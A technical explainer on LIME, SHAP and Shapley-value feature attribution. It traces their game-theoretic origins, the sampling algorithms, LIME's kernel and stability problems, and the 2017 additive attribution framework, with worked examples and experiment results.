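# LIME, SHAP and the unified approach to explaining model predictions

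## Feature attribution and the sharing of credit before 2016

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. Both are feature attribution methods, which give each feature, or model input, a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP bases these numbers on the Shapley value, a rule that game theorists have used since 1953 to divide credit for a joint result. Statisticians and computer scientists were applying that rule to models well before SHAP.

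Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. The average applicant gets 80%, but this applicant gets 55% and is refused. A feature attribution of that prediction might be: short credit history, −22 points; existing debts, −8; income, −5; steady job, +10. These add up to −25, the gap between 55% and 80%. The 80% is the base value, the output expected before anything is known about this applicant. Lenders have legal reasons to want such a list. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) includes the adverse action notices of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act among the growing official demands for explanation.

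The list is a local explanation, because it concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for instance which features matter most across all applicants. In a linear model the two are closely related. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) use the model $f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1-3x_2+4$, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The coefficients 2 and −3 describe the model as a whole. For the input (½, ⅓), a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is zero for both features. That gives 2 × ½ = 1 for $x_1$ and −3 × ⅓ = −1 for $x_2$. The contributions cancel, so the prediction equals the base value of 4.

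Nothing so simple works for a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, where features interact. For example, how much a missed payment matters may depend on income. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives the usual argument for explaining individual predictions, which is that no short summary covers a complex model as a whole, but the relationships around one particular prediction are easier to describe.

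Many explanation methods work for only one type of model. A model-agnostic method needs just the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on anything that makes predictions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, wanted such a method so that people who replace their model with a better one of a different type could keep the kind of explanation they have learned to read. The drawback is that one can only change the inputs and observe the effect on the output.

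The obvious way to do that is to change one feature at a time, but this can fail. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two parts is 1. If either 1 is hidden while the other stays visible, the answer is still certain. Each part therefore gets a contribution of zero, which leaves the result unexplained. A loan that either of two guarantors would have secured has the same structure. The problem also arises with real data. For *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick trained a classifier on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single feature had any influence on the outcome.

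To do better, one has to remove several features together, see how the prediction changes, and split the credit among them by some rule.

### The Shapley value

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published such a rule in 1953. It applies to a cooperative game, which consists of a set of players and a characteristic function, $v$, that gives the worth of every coalition. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit each day depends on which employees come to work. The owner knows the profit for every combination of employees and has to decide how to divide the pay.

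A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the coalition's worth with that player minus its worth without. The trouble is that this depends on who is already there. An electrician adds a lot on a day when no other electrician has turned up, and not much otherwise. Shapley's answer was to average the marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could arrive. For player $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ players:

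$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that lacks player $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of players in it. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, and the players after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders.

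Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the Shapley value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Datta and colleagues explain that one forms this coalition by first drawing its size, with every size from 0 to $n-1$ equally likely, and then its members. The Banzhaf index, a rival measure, instead makes every coalition equally likely.

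Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give an example small enough to work by hand. In a parliament of 100 members, parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. A vote needs a simple majority, so any two parties can pass one together but no party can alone. The characteristic function is 1 for a coalition that can pass a vote and 0 for one that cannot.

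| Order of joining | Party whose arrival secures the majority |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Each party tips the vote in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of ⅓. The formula gives the same value for C, which adds something only when it joins A alone or B alone, and each of those cases has weight 1!·1!/3! = ⅙. C, with two seats, therefore has as much power as A or B, with 49 each. If two seats moved from B to A, A could pass everything by itself. A's value would rise to 1, and B's would fall to 0 along with C's, even though B would still hold 47 seats.

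Shapley started from conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only one rule, averaging over orders, meets them all. Modern accounts usually list four conditions. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the worth of the full coalition minus the worth of the empty one. Symmetry requires two players who add the same amount to every coalition to get the same share. Nullity gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Linearity requires that when the payoffs of two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games, and that multiplying all payoffs by a constant multiplies the shares by the same constant.

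Beechey and colleagues treat nullity as a consequence of efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but it does not follow from those conditions in this form. Splitting the total equally satisfies all three and still gives a share to players who contribute nothing. The mistake may come from Shapley's own list, which had three conditions. In the version reproduced in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the efficiency condition applies to any group that includes every contributing player, so it already implies nullity.

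Datta and colleagues saw little intuitive sense in requiring linearity for explanations, because multiplying the measured quantity by a constant would multiply every feature's influence as well. This objection seems odd, since switching from probabilities to percentages does exactly this, and one would want the influences to follow. They could avoid the condition anyway, because Peyton Young had shown in 1985 that monotonicity can replace both linearity and nullity. Monotonicity means that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's share must be at least as large too. Only the Shapley value satisfies monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) later drew on Young's result in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* for the three properties behind SHAP.

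### From games to models

To apply this to a prediction, one treats the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. The characteristic function is hard to define because it has to give the model's output when only some of the features are known, and most models cannot run on an input with missing values.

Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, applied the Shapley value to multiple regression, which fits a formula to predict one quantity from several others. When two predictors are strongly correlated, such as a person's income and the tax they pay, the data provide little basis for dividing the effect between them. The coefficients become unreliable, and a predictor that should be useful can appear to make the fit worse. Lipovetsky and Conklin therefore used the Shapley value to divide the quality of the fit among the predictors. Other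 statisticians had arrived at the same division some years earlier without noticing that it was Shapley's.

Lundberg and Lee, who call this approach Shapley regression values, describe it as a method for explaining single predictions. For every subset of the other features, one trains a model with feature $i$ and another without it, and compares their outputs for the input in question. The value for feature $i$ is the average of these differences, weighted as in Shapley's formula. Lipovetsky and Conklin used the approach to measure the comparative importance of predictors in the model as a whole. In both uses, a missing feature is left out of training, so no value has to be substituted for it.

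The exact formula takes a great deal of computation because it needs the worth of every coalition of features. Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so $n$ features form $2^n$ coalitions. The formula therefore requires 1,024 evaluations for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. If each evaluation means training a new model, the computation is slow even for ten features.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko also began with retraining, in work from 2009, but dropped it in their 2010 paper. Retraining requires the original training data and learning algorithm, so the method is no longer model-agnostic. It also compares many different models, when the user wanted to know about one. In 2010 they instead kept the model fixed and filled in the missing features. To calculate the worth of a coalition, they held its features at their values in the input, averaged the predictions over all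 possible values of the other features, and subtracted the average prediction with no feature held fixed. The choice of values for the missing features proved contentious, though the serious dispute over it came only after 2019.

This gives a sensible answer for "1 OR 1". Three of the four combinations of 0 and 1 make the expression true, so the base value is ¾. Revealing either 1 makes the expression certain to be true, a gain of ¼, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Each part comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ⅛, and together they account for the whole ¼.

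Filling in does away with the retraining, but the $2^n$ coalitions remain, and the worth of each is now itself an average over a possibly enormous number of fill-ins. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's way out was to sample. To estimate the contribution of feature $i$ to the prediction for an input $x$:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random input $y$.
2. Build two hybrid inputs. In both, the features that come before $i$ in the order take their values from $x$, and the features that come after $i$ take theirs from $y$. Feature $i$ itself has its value from $x$ in one hybrid and from $y$ in the other.
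3. Run the model on both hybrids and subtract one output from the other.
4. Repeat many times and average the differences.

The average converges to the exact Shapley value. The number of samples needed per feature depends on how much the differences vary, not on the number of features. For outputs between 0 and 1, about 65,000 samples per feature are enough in the worst case to put 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true contribution. In the experiments, about a thousand gave a reasonably low error. Most explanations took less than a minute on an ordinary laptop of the time. The method was slow on a heart arrhythmia data set with 279 features, where a single explanation of one model took more than an hour. An exact calculation was infeasible there because the number of feature subsets, 2 to the power 279, has 84 digits.

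The attributions describe what the model has learned, whether or not it is correct. In the 2010 experiments, a decision tree and a random forest (a large set of trees that vote) classified the same animal as a bird. The decision tree relied on the animal's feathers, while the random forest also relied on its two legs and its lack of teeth and hair. Another model had overfitted a data set of pure noise, and its explanation correctly showed influential features, because the model had learned a pattern that the data did not contain. A user therefore cannot take an attribution as evidence about the animals or borrowers themselves.

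Štrumbelj and Kononenko followed this up in 2013 with a more efficient sampling scheme, which draws more samples for the features whose differences vary most. They also tested the explanations on 122 computer science students, who solved small prediction tasks with pencil and paper. In one task, the students had to work out how a model predicted a cricket's chirps per minute from the temperature, the humidity and the cricket's length. Only temperature mattered. The students first worked from examples alone, and then from examples with feature contributions attached. Their errors were significantly lower with the contributions, both for the 56 students who did the same task twice and for the 66 who got a different task the second time. Because the task with contributions always came second, practice may account for part of the improvement. Štrumbelj and Kononenko thought this unlikely, given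 how short and simple the tasks were.

Datta and colleagues, who were concerned about discrimination, independently developed a nearly identical sampling method. Their framework, Quantitative Input Influence, replaces an input with a random value from the population and measures the change in some quantity of interest. That quantity can be one person's classification or the gap in approval rates between two groups, so the framework covers more than feature attribution. For example, a moving company's hiring model might receive both an applicant's gender and their ability to lift heavy weights. Because these inputs are correlated, a correlation between gender and hiring would not show which one the model uses. If randomising the gender of every female applicant leaves the share of women hired unchanged, while randomising their lifting ability raises it, then the model is using lifting ability.

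To handle inputs that act only in combination, Datta and colleagues used the Shapley value to average each input's marginal influence. In one example, the census classifier put a 23-year-old man, "Mr. X", in the low-income class although he had reported more than $14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 are in that class. According to the Shapley values, the main influences were his marital status, position in the household and education, not his ethnicity or his country of origin, Vietnam, which he might well have suspected. Computing such a report took between 7 and 10 seconds for three of the four types of model they tried, and 42 minutes for the fourth, a support vector machine that is slow to make even one prediction.

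### Terms from reinforcement learning

Researchers later applied these methods to reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, made up of state features such as a vehicle's speed or the angle of a robot's joint, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones discounted. Beechey and colleagues write it as $G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$, where $R$ is a reward and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action, for an agent that follows a given policy. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers computes the policy, the value function or both, so researchers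 cannot read a state feature's influence from a table or a few coefficients.

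## LIME in 2016: a simple model fitted around one prediction

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method gives a number to every feature, which is too many to read when a text classifier uses thousands of words. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) aimed to explain any model's predictions with explanations short enough for people to check against what they already know. In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor then decides whether to act on the prediction.

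Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted to help people decide whether a model as a whole is fit to use. They thought accuracy on held-out data was a poor guide, because those data often share the faults of the training data. In one known case, patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome being predicted. A model that uses the ID numbers will do well in testing and fail on new patients. The problem is hard to spot in the raw data but obvious once an explanation lists "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction.

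LIME imitates the complex model with a simple one, called the explanation model, which only has to match the complex model near the input being explained. A curved surface looks almost flat up close. Similarly, a linear model may approximate a neural network well enough for small changes to one input, even if it is badly wrong elsewhere.

### The algorithm

Suppose a classifier gives the review "This film has a dull plot but truly wonderful acting" a 70% chance of being positive. LIME explains the 70% as follows:

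1. Write the review as a simplified input, here a string of ten ones, one for each word.
2. Make many altered copies of the string by changing ones to zeros at random. The number of ones to change is random too.
3. Turn each copy back into text by deleting the words marked zero, run the classifier on it and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how near it is to the original review.
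5. Choose the $K$ words that best account for the recorded outputs, using a technique called Lasso.
6. Fit a linear model on those $K$ words by weighted least squares.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. If "wonderful" gets +0.3, its presence adds about 30 percentage points to the predicted probability in texts similar to this one. The explanation is given in terms of words even if the classifier turns them into long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

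Formally, LIME looks for the explanation model $g$, out of a family $G$ of simple models, that minimises a loss plus a penalty for complexity:

$$\min_{g\in G}\;\Bigl[\,\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2\;+\;\Omega(g)\,\Bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the complex model, $x$ is the input to explain, $z'$ is an altered copy of $x$ in simplified form, and $z$ is the same copy in the form that $f$ accepts. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' outputs, each multiplied by $\pi_x(z)$, the nearness of $z$ to $x$. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ features and zero otherwise.

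Finding the best $K$ features exactly would mean comparing a vast number of subsets, so LIME uses Lasso instead. Lasso is least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which keeps many of them at exactly zero. LIME relaxes the penalty, letting features enter the model one by one, and stops when it has $K$ of them. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero coefficients, so the final fit in step 6 omits it.

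Nearness comes from an exponential kernel, a function that falls towards zero as the distance $D$ grows:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The kernel width $\sigma$ determines how fast it falls. For text, $D$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two strings of ones and zeros. If $k$ of $d$ words are left, it equals $1-\sqrt{k/d}$. For the ten-word review and a width of 0.25, the weights are:

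| Words removed | Cosine distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.293 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.684 | 0.0006 |

A copy with one word missing therefore counts almost four times as much as a copy with five missing, and a copy with a single word left hardly counts at all. The released software uses a kernel whose weights fall more slowly. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) gives its formula, which has $2\sigma^2$ where the LIME paper has $\sigma^2$. This raises the three weights to about 0.98, 0.50 and 0.024. Lundberg and Lee later kept the regression but replaced the kernel with one that yields Shapley values.

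### Text, images and tables

The software is a Python package, lime, and many people who use LIME use its default settings:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one means | the word is present | the image patch is visible | the value is in the same range as the original |
| A zero means | every occurrence of the word is gone | a filler such as grey covers the patch | the value is in another range |
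| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Altered copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

For images, the features are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels that a standard segmentation program finds before LIME starts. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on Google's Inception network with a picture that the network labelled "electric guitar" (32%), "acoustic guitar" (24%) and "Labrador" (21%). The guitar was acoustic. The superpixels with the most weight for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes, while explaining one from a random forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. Researchers later applied the image version to agents that play Atari games.

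Tables need more preparation, because LIME has to fill in the missing values. By default, the package divides each numerical column into quartiles, four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training data. To make each altered copy, the package's module for tables, *lime tabular*, randomly picks a range for each column, in proportion to how often that range occurs in the training data, and then draws a value inside it. The simplified input has a one for each column where the copy's value is in the same range as the original row's value. An explanation of a loan decision would therefore give a weight to "income between 30,000 and 45,000" rather than to the applicant's exact income.

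Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, point out that two rows whose values fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ. The module also samples each column separately, so it ignores correlations and may well pair a high income with a low tax bill.

The default kernel width grows with the number of columns, so however wide the table is, a copy that differs from the original row in every column still has a weight of about 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy that matches in every column. Because near and far copies differ so little in weight, the default table version of LIME is much less local than its name suggests.

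The package also picks features differently from the paper, with lasso only as an option. By default it uses ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients and so shrinks them without setting any to zero. If the user asks for six features or fewer, the package adds them one at a time. Otherwise it keeps the features with the largest weights.

### Choosing which explanations to read

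One explanation reveals little about a whole model, and reading thousands would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME (submodular pick LIME), which selects a varied set of $B$ explanations, where $B$ is the number a person is willing to read.

SP-LIME first explains every input in a collection. Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute weight of feature $j$ in explanation $i$. The overall importance of a feature is $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so a word that matters in many explanations scores highly. The coverage of a set $V$ of explanations is the total importance of all the features that appear in it at least once:

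$$c(V,W,I)=\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}_{[\exists i\in V:\,W_{ij}>0]}\;I_j$$

A word that appears in more than one chosen explanation counts only once. Suppose explanation A contains words with importance 3 and 2, B contains the same word of importance 3 and another of importance 1, and C contains one new word of importance 2. On its own, B covers a total importance of 4 and C covers 2. But once A is chosen, B adds only 1 and C adds 2, so A and C are the better pair.

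Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. SP-LIME therefore picks explanations one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most coverage. Coverage is submodular, which means that an explanation never adds more to a set than it would have added to a smaller part of that set. A classic result shows that, for such functions, this greedy procedure reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The guarantee does not extend to the accuracy of the individual explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had no pick step for images, because a superpixel in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

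### The 2016 experiments

In the first test, Ribeiro and colleagues used models simple enough that they knew which words each prediction depended on. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten words, then checked how many of these words appeared in a ten-word explanation. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average, for both types of model and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removes one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction, as in the "1 OR 1" problem. The test did not check whether LIME gave the words the right weights.

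Another test simulated a user choosing between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. These words correlated with the verdict in the training and validation data but not in the final test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% in validation but by at least 5% on the final test. The simulated user had an easier task than a real one because it knew which words were artificial. It distrusted any of them that appeared in an explanation and chose the model with fewer suspect predictions. Over 800 runs, it picked the better model more often with LIME than with the greedy method, and SP-LIME helped most when the user saw only a few explanations.

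The experiments with people used posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. A classifier trained to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity looked excellent, but LIME's explanations featured words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many such features by hand, and tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

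| Classifier | Original test set | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone relying on the original test set would have chosen the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 in each condition. The workers compared both classifiers' explanations for six posts, with six words in each explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. They did well with every method, but better with LIME than with greedy explanations, and better with SP-LIME's selection of posts than with a random one. Few of them could have judged a list of blood test results, but this task suited them because anyone can see that "Host" is a bad reason to call a post atheist.

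Mechanical Turk workers could also repair the bad classifier. Ten of them marked words they thought it should not use, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it once for each worker. Five new workers then did the same for each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more for each of the 50 that followed. Accuracy on the web pages rose over the three rounds, and each chain of three workers took about eleven minutes in total. With SP-LIME, each chain removed 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them.

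In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs they had chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed its predictions for ten pictures to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier had mislabelled two of the ten pictures, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

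| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues built the bad model on purpose to find out whether people would notice, so the study isn't evidence that image classifiers often make this mistake. It also had no comparison group that took a second look without explanations, so some of the change may have come from asking twice. But a second look alone seems unlikely to have led 13 more students to think of the snow.

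### Different answers from run to run

LIME alters its copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues underestimated this problem because they thought the low weight of distant copies made the method fairly robust to the noise. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 altered copies and selected five features. Only three features were selected in every run, and their order varied. Lasso probably made the instability worse, because it tends to let in spurious features early.

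The noise affects some predictions more than others. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 50 runs, LIME kept choosing the same five features, including race and age.

The simplest remedy is to use more copies. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights for text settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves a similar result for images. These proofs don't show how many copies are enough in practice. At the default width, the number that the text proof requires includes a factor of $e^{160}$, which has 70 digits.

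Zhou and colleagues let the data decide. Each time Lasso is about to add a feature, their method, S-LIME, tests whether the leading candidate is significantly ahead of the runner-up. If it is not, S-LIME increases the number of copies from $n$ to

$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p}}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the result of the test, $\alpha$ the required significance level and $Z$ the corresponding point on the normal curve. With $p=0.16$ and $\alpha=0.05$, for example, it needs about 2.7 times as many copies. If two features matter equally, no number of copies will separate them, so the user has to set an upper limit.

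According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), DLIME avoids the randomness by replacing random copies with a cluster of real data points, so it gives the same answer every time. That answer can still be wrong, and the method needs data that a user may not have.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, instead attributed the differences between runs to the kernel. In their example, two runs on one image had an overlap of less than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, even with 16,384 copies. With a kernel width of 0.25, hiding just one superpixel reduces a copy's weight to about one ten-millionth. Almost every copy then has almost no weight, and the ridge penalty pulls all the coefficients towards zero. GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling, so that most copies are close to the original and all of them count equally. Tan, Tian and Li proved that this leads to the same explanation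 as LIME with far fewer copies.

The remedy makes sense, but the diagnosis does not fit the package's default settings. Tan and colleagues measure distance by the number of hidden superpixels, whereas the package uses cosine distance for images, which gives a copy with one of 20 superpixels hidden a weight of about 0.99. Their kernel is so extreme that, at a width of 0.25, their own sampling rule would hide any given superpixel about once in nine million copies.

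Measurements from 2026 are more favourable to LIME on images, though they use different scales. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten LIME runs on each of 100 images. The rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed at 0.889 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. Filling the hidden patches with realistic image content did not make the explanations more consistent; the two variants that did so scored lower, at 0.852 and 0.723.

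On other data, LIME's stability depends heavily on the type of model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gives LIME a stability score of 0.791 for a random forest on German credit data, but only 0.636 for LightGBM, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors. LIME scored lower than SHAP throughout. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) also found that LIME depended more on the type of classifier than SHAP did. LIME became less stable as the event records used for prediction got longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for a tree-based model.

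### How near is near?

Unlimited computing power would eliminate sampling noise but not the problem of choosing a neighbourhood, which is more serious. Suppose a text has two words, and the model's output is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. The text has four versions: both words, either word alone, and neither. If LIME fits its linear model to these four with equal weights, each word gets ½ and the constant term is ¼. With cosine distance and a width of 0.25, the empty text has almost no weight, and the output is 1 for all the other versions, so both words get about zero. Only the kernel width has changed, not the model or the text. With equal weights, the word scores and constant term also add up to 1¼ for the full text, where the model's output is 1, because LIME does not require the sum to equal the prediction.

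Zhang and colleagues found the same sort of dependence in an experiment. They made up data with eight features, using a decision tree to sort the points into six groups and three features to decide the label within each group. They then trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from every group. LIME mostly picked the three features that do the sorting, and in some groups it picked these instead of the features that matter locally. For a point in one of those groups, LIME found the right local features when they drew the copies from a range ten times smaller. Neither answer is exactly wrong, because the sorting features do change the prediction if one moves far enough from the point. The user has to decide how far is relevant. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME still has difficulty finding the locally important features of a model that follows different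 rules in different regions.

In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg analysed how a slightly simplified version of LIME for tabular data explains models that people already understand. For the linear model $10x_1-10x_2$, with eight further features that the model ignores, LIME at a width of 1 gave the first two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1 and the rest zero. The features and signs are right, but the weights are very unequal even though the model's two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

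Garreau and von Luxburg later showed that, with the package's actual distance measure, the width doesn't affect the weights for a linear model, but the number of ranges does. A feature's weight is its slope times the difference between the average value in the input's own range and the average of the other ranges. For example, suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the input has the value 1. With four ranges, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input's own range averages 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so the weight is 3.33 times the slope. With five ranges, the input falls in the middle one, which averages 0, as do the other four together, so the weight is zero whatever the slope.

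Zero is arguably the better of the two answers, although Garreau and von Luxburg object that changing the number of ranges should not erase a feature that matters. By Štrumbelj and Kononenko's rule, the contribution is the slope times the distance from the average, and that distance is 1 here. The answer of zero, from five ranges, is off by 1, while the answer from four ranges is off by 2.33.

For more complex models, the width can even change the sign of a weight. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this in wine data, and Mardaoui and Garreau saw it in a text, where the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. The default width of 0.25 is close to where the sign changes, and Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose a width. In *s-LIME* (unrelated to S-LIME), Gaudel and colleagues (2022) got weights of zero for every feature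 at a width of 0.1, and a different ranking of features when they raised the width from 0.75 to 100.

These analyses also show some of LIME's strengths. For a linear model of text, the weight of a word is roughly its coefficient times its numerical value in that text. For small decision trees, the words that decide the outcome get large weights. In tables, features that the model ignores get a weight of zero. If a model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of theirs, which is the linearity that Shapley required of a fair division.

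Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, which keep the weights away from the region where they vanish or change sign but make the explanation less local. OptiLIME, another variant, searches for the width that best balances stability and fidelity for each input, which takes extra computing time. Fidelity is how closely the explanation model matches the complex one near the input. *ABLE* (2025) treats both stability and fidelity as essential to a useful explanation, but OptiLIME's need to balance them suggests that LIME cannot maximise both at once.

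Adjusting the kernel width cannot make up for a poor choice of features. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures LIME's consistency separately for each way of dividing up a page, because each weight applies to a particular region and is meaningless without it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this kind of limit from the start. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, hiding patches will not reveal the reason, since the tone belongs to the whole picture.

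## The 2017 framework: one form for six methods

By 2017 there were many methods for explaining a single prediction, including LIME, and on the surface they had little in common. Some fitted a regression, others averaged over coalitions of features, and others passed numbers backwards through a neural network. They could disagree about the same prediction, and users had no good way to tell whether the methods measured different things or one was worse. A reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper welcomed it partly because researchers had developed most earlier methods "ad-hoc".

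Lundberg and Lee treated each explanation as a model itself. They wrote six existing methods in one form and argued that only one set of numbers in that form has certain desirable properties. Their argument for uniqueness contains an error that is easy to repair.

### Additive feature attribution

An additive feature attribution is an explanation model that consists of a base value plus one number for each feature present:

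$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

Here $z'$ is a simplified input of $M$ ones and zeros, $\phi_0$ is the base value and $\phi_i$ is the number given to feature $i$. The explanation of the refused loan is $g(z')=80-22z'_1-8z'_2-5z'_3+10z'_4$. With all four features present, it gives 55, the applicant's actual score. It also gives a score for every other coalition, such as 58 when only the short credit history is known. The bank's model may well give different scores for those coalitions, since the explanation has only five numbers to describe the outputs for 16 coalitions.

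LIME and the three earlier methods based on Shapley values all produce explanations like this. So do two methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. DeepLIFT compares the network's output with its output for a reference input, which the user picks to be typical or uninformative. It works backwards from the output, dividing the difference among the neurons that produced it, until every input has a share. The shares add up to $f(x)-f(r)$, where $r$ is the reference input. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the network, and DeepLIFT's developers say it is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero.

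The six methods differ in what the ones and zeros mean, and in the base value:

| Method | A one means | A zero means | Base value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | the word, image patch or range of values is present | it is absent | the constant term of the fitted linear model |
| DeepLIFT | the input has its actual value | it has its reference value | the output for the reference input |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | the input has its actual value | it is zero | zero, the output neuron's reference activation |
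| Shapley regression values | the feature was used in training | it was left out of training | the prediction of a model trained on no features |
| Shapley sampling values | the feature has its actual value | its value comes from the training data | the average prediction |
| Quantitative Input Influence | the input has its actual value | its value comes from a random member of the population | the average output with every input randomised |

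Any $M+1$ numbers define an additive explanation model, so the definition of this class cannot separate good methods from bad ones. Chen and colleagues, who included Lundberg and Lee, later described the class more narrowly, as methods whose attributions sum to a specific value such as the prediction. Read strictly, that description excludes LIME. The common form is still useful because the methods then differ only in what they mean by an absent feature and how they choose the numbers.

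### Three properties

Let $f_x(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in coalition $S$ are present. Lundberg and Lee wanted the attributions to have three properties.

Local accuracy requires the explanation to match the model on the input being explained:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i x'_i$$

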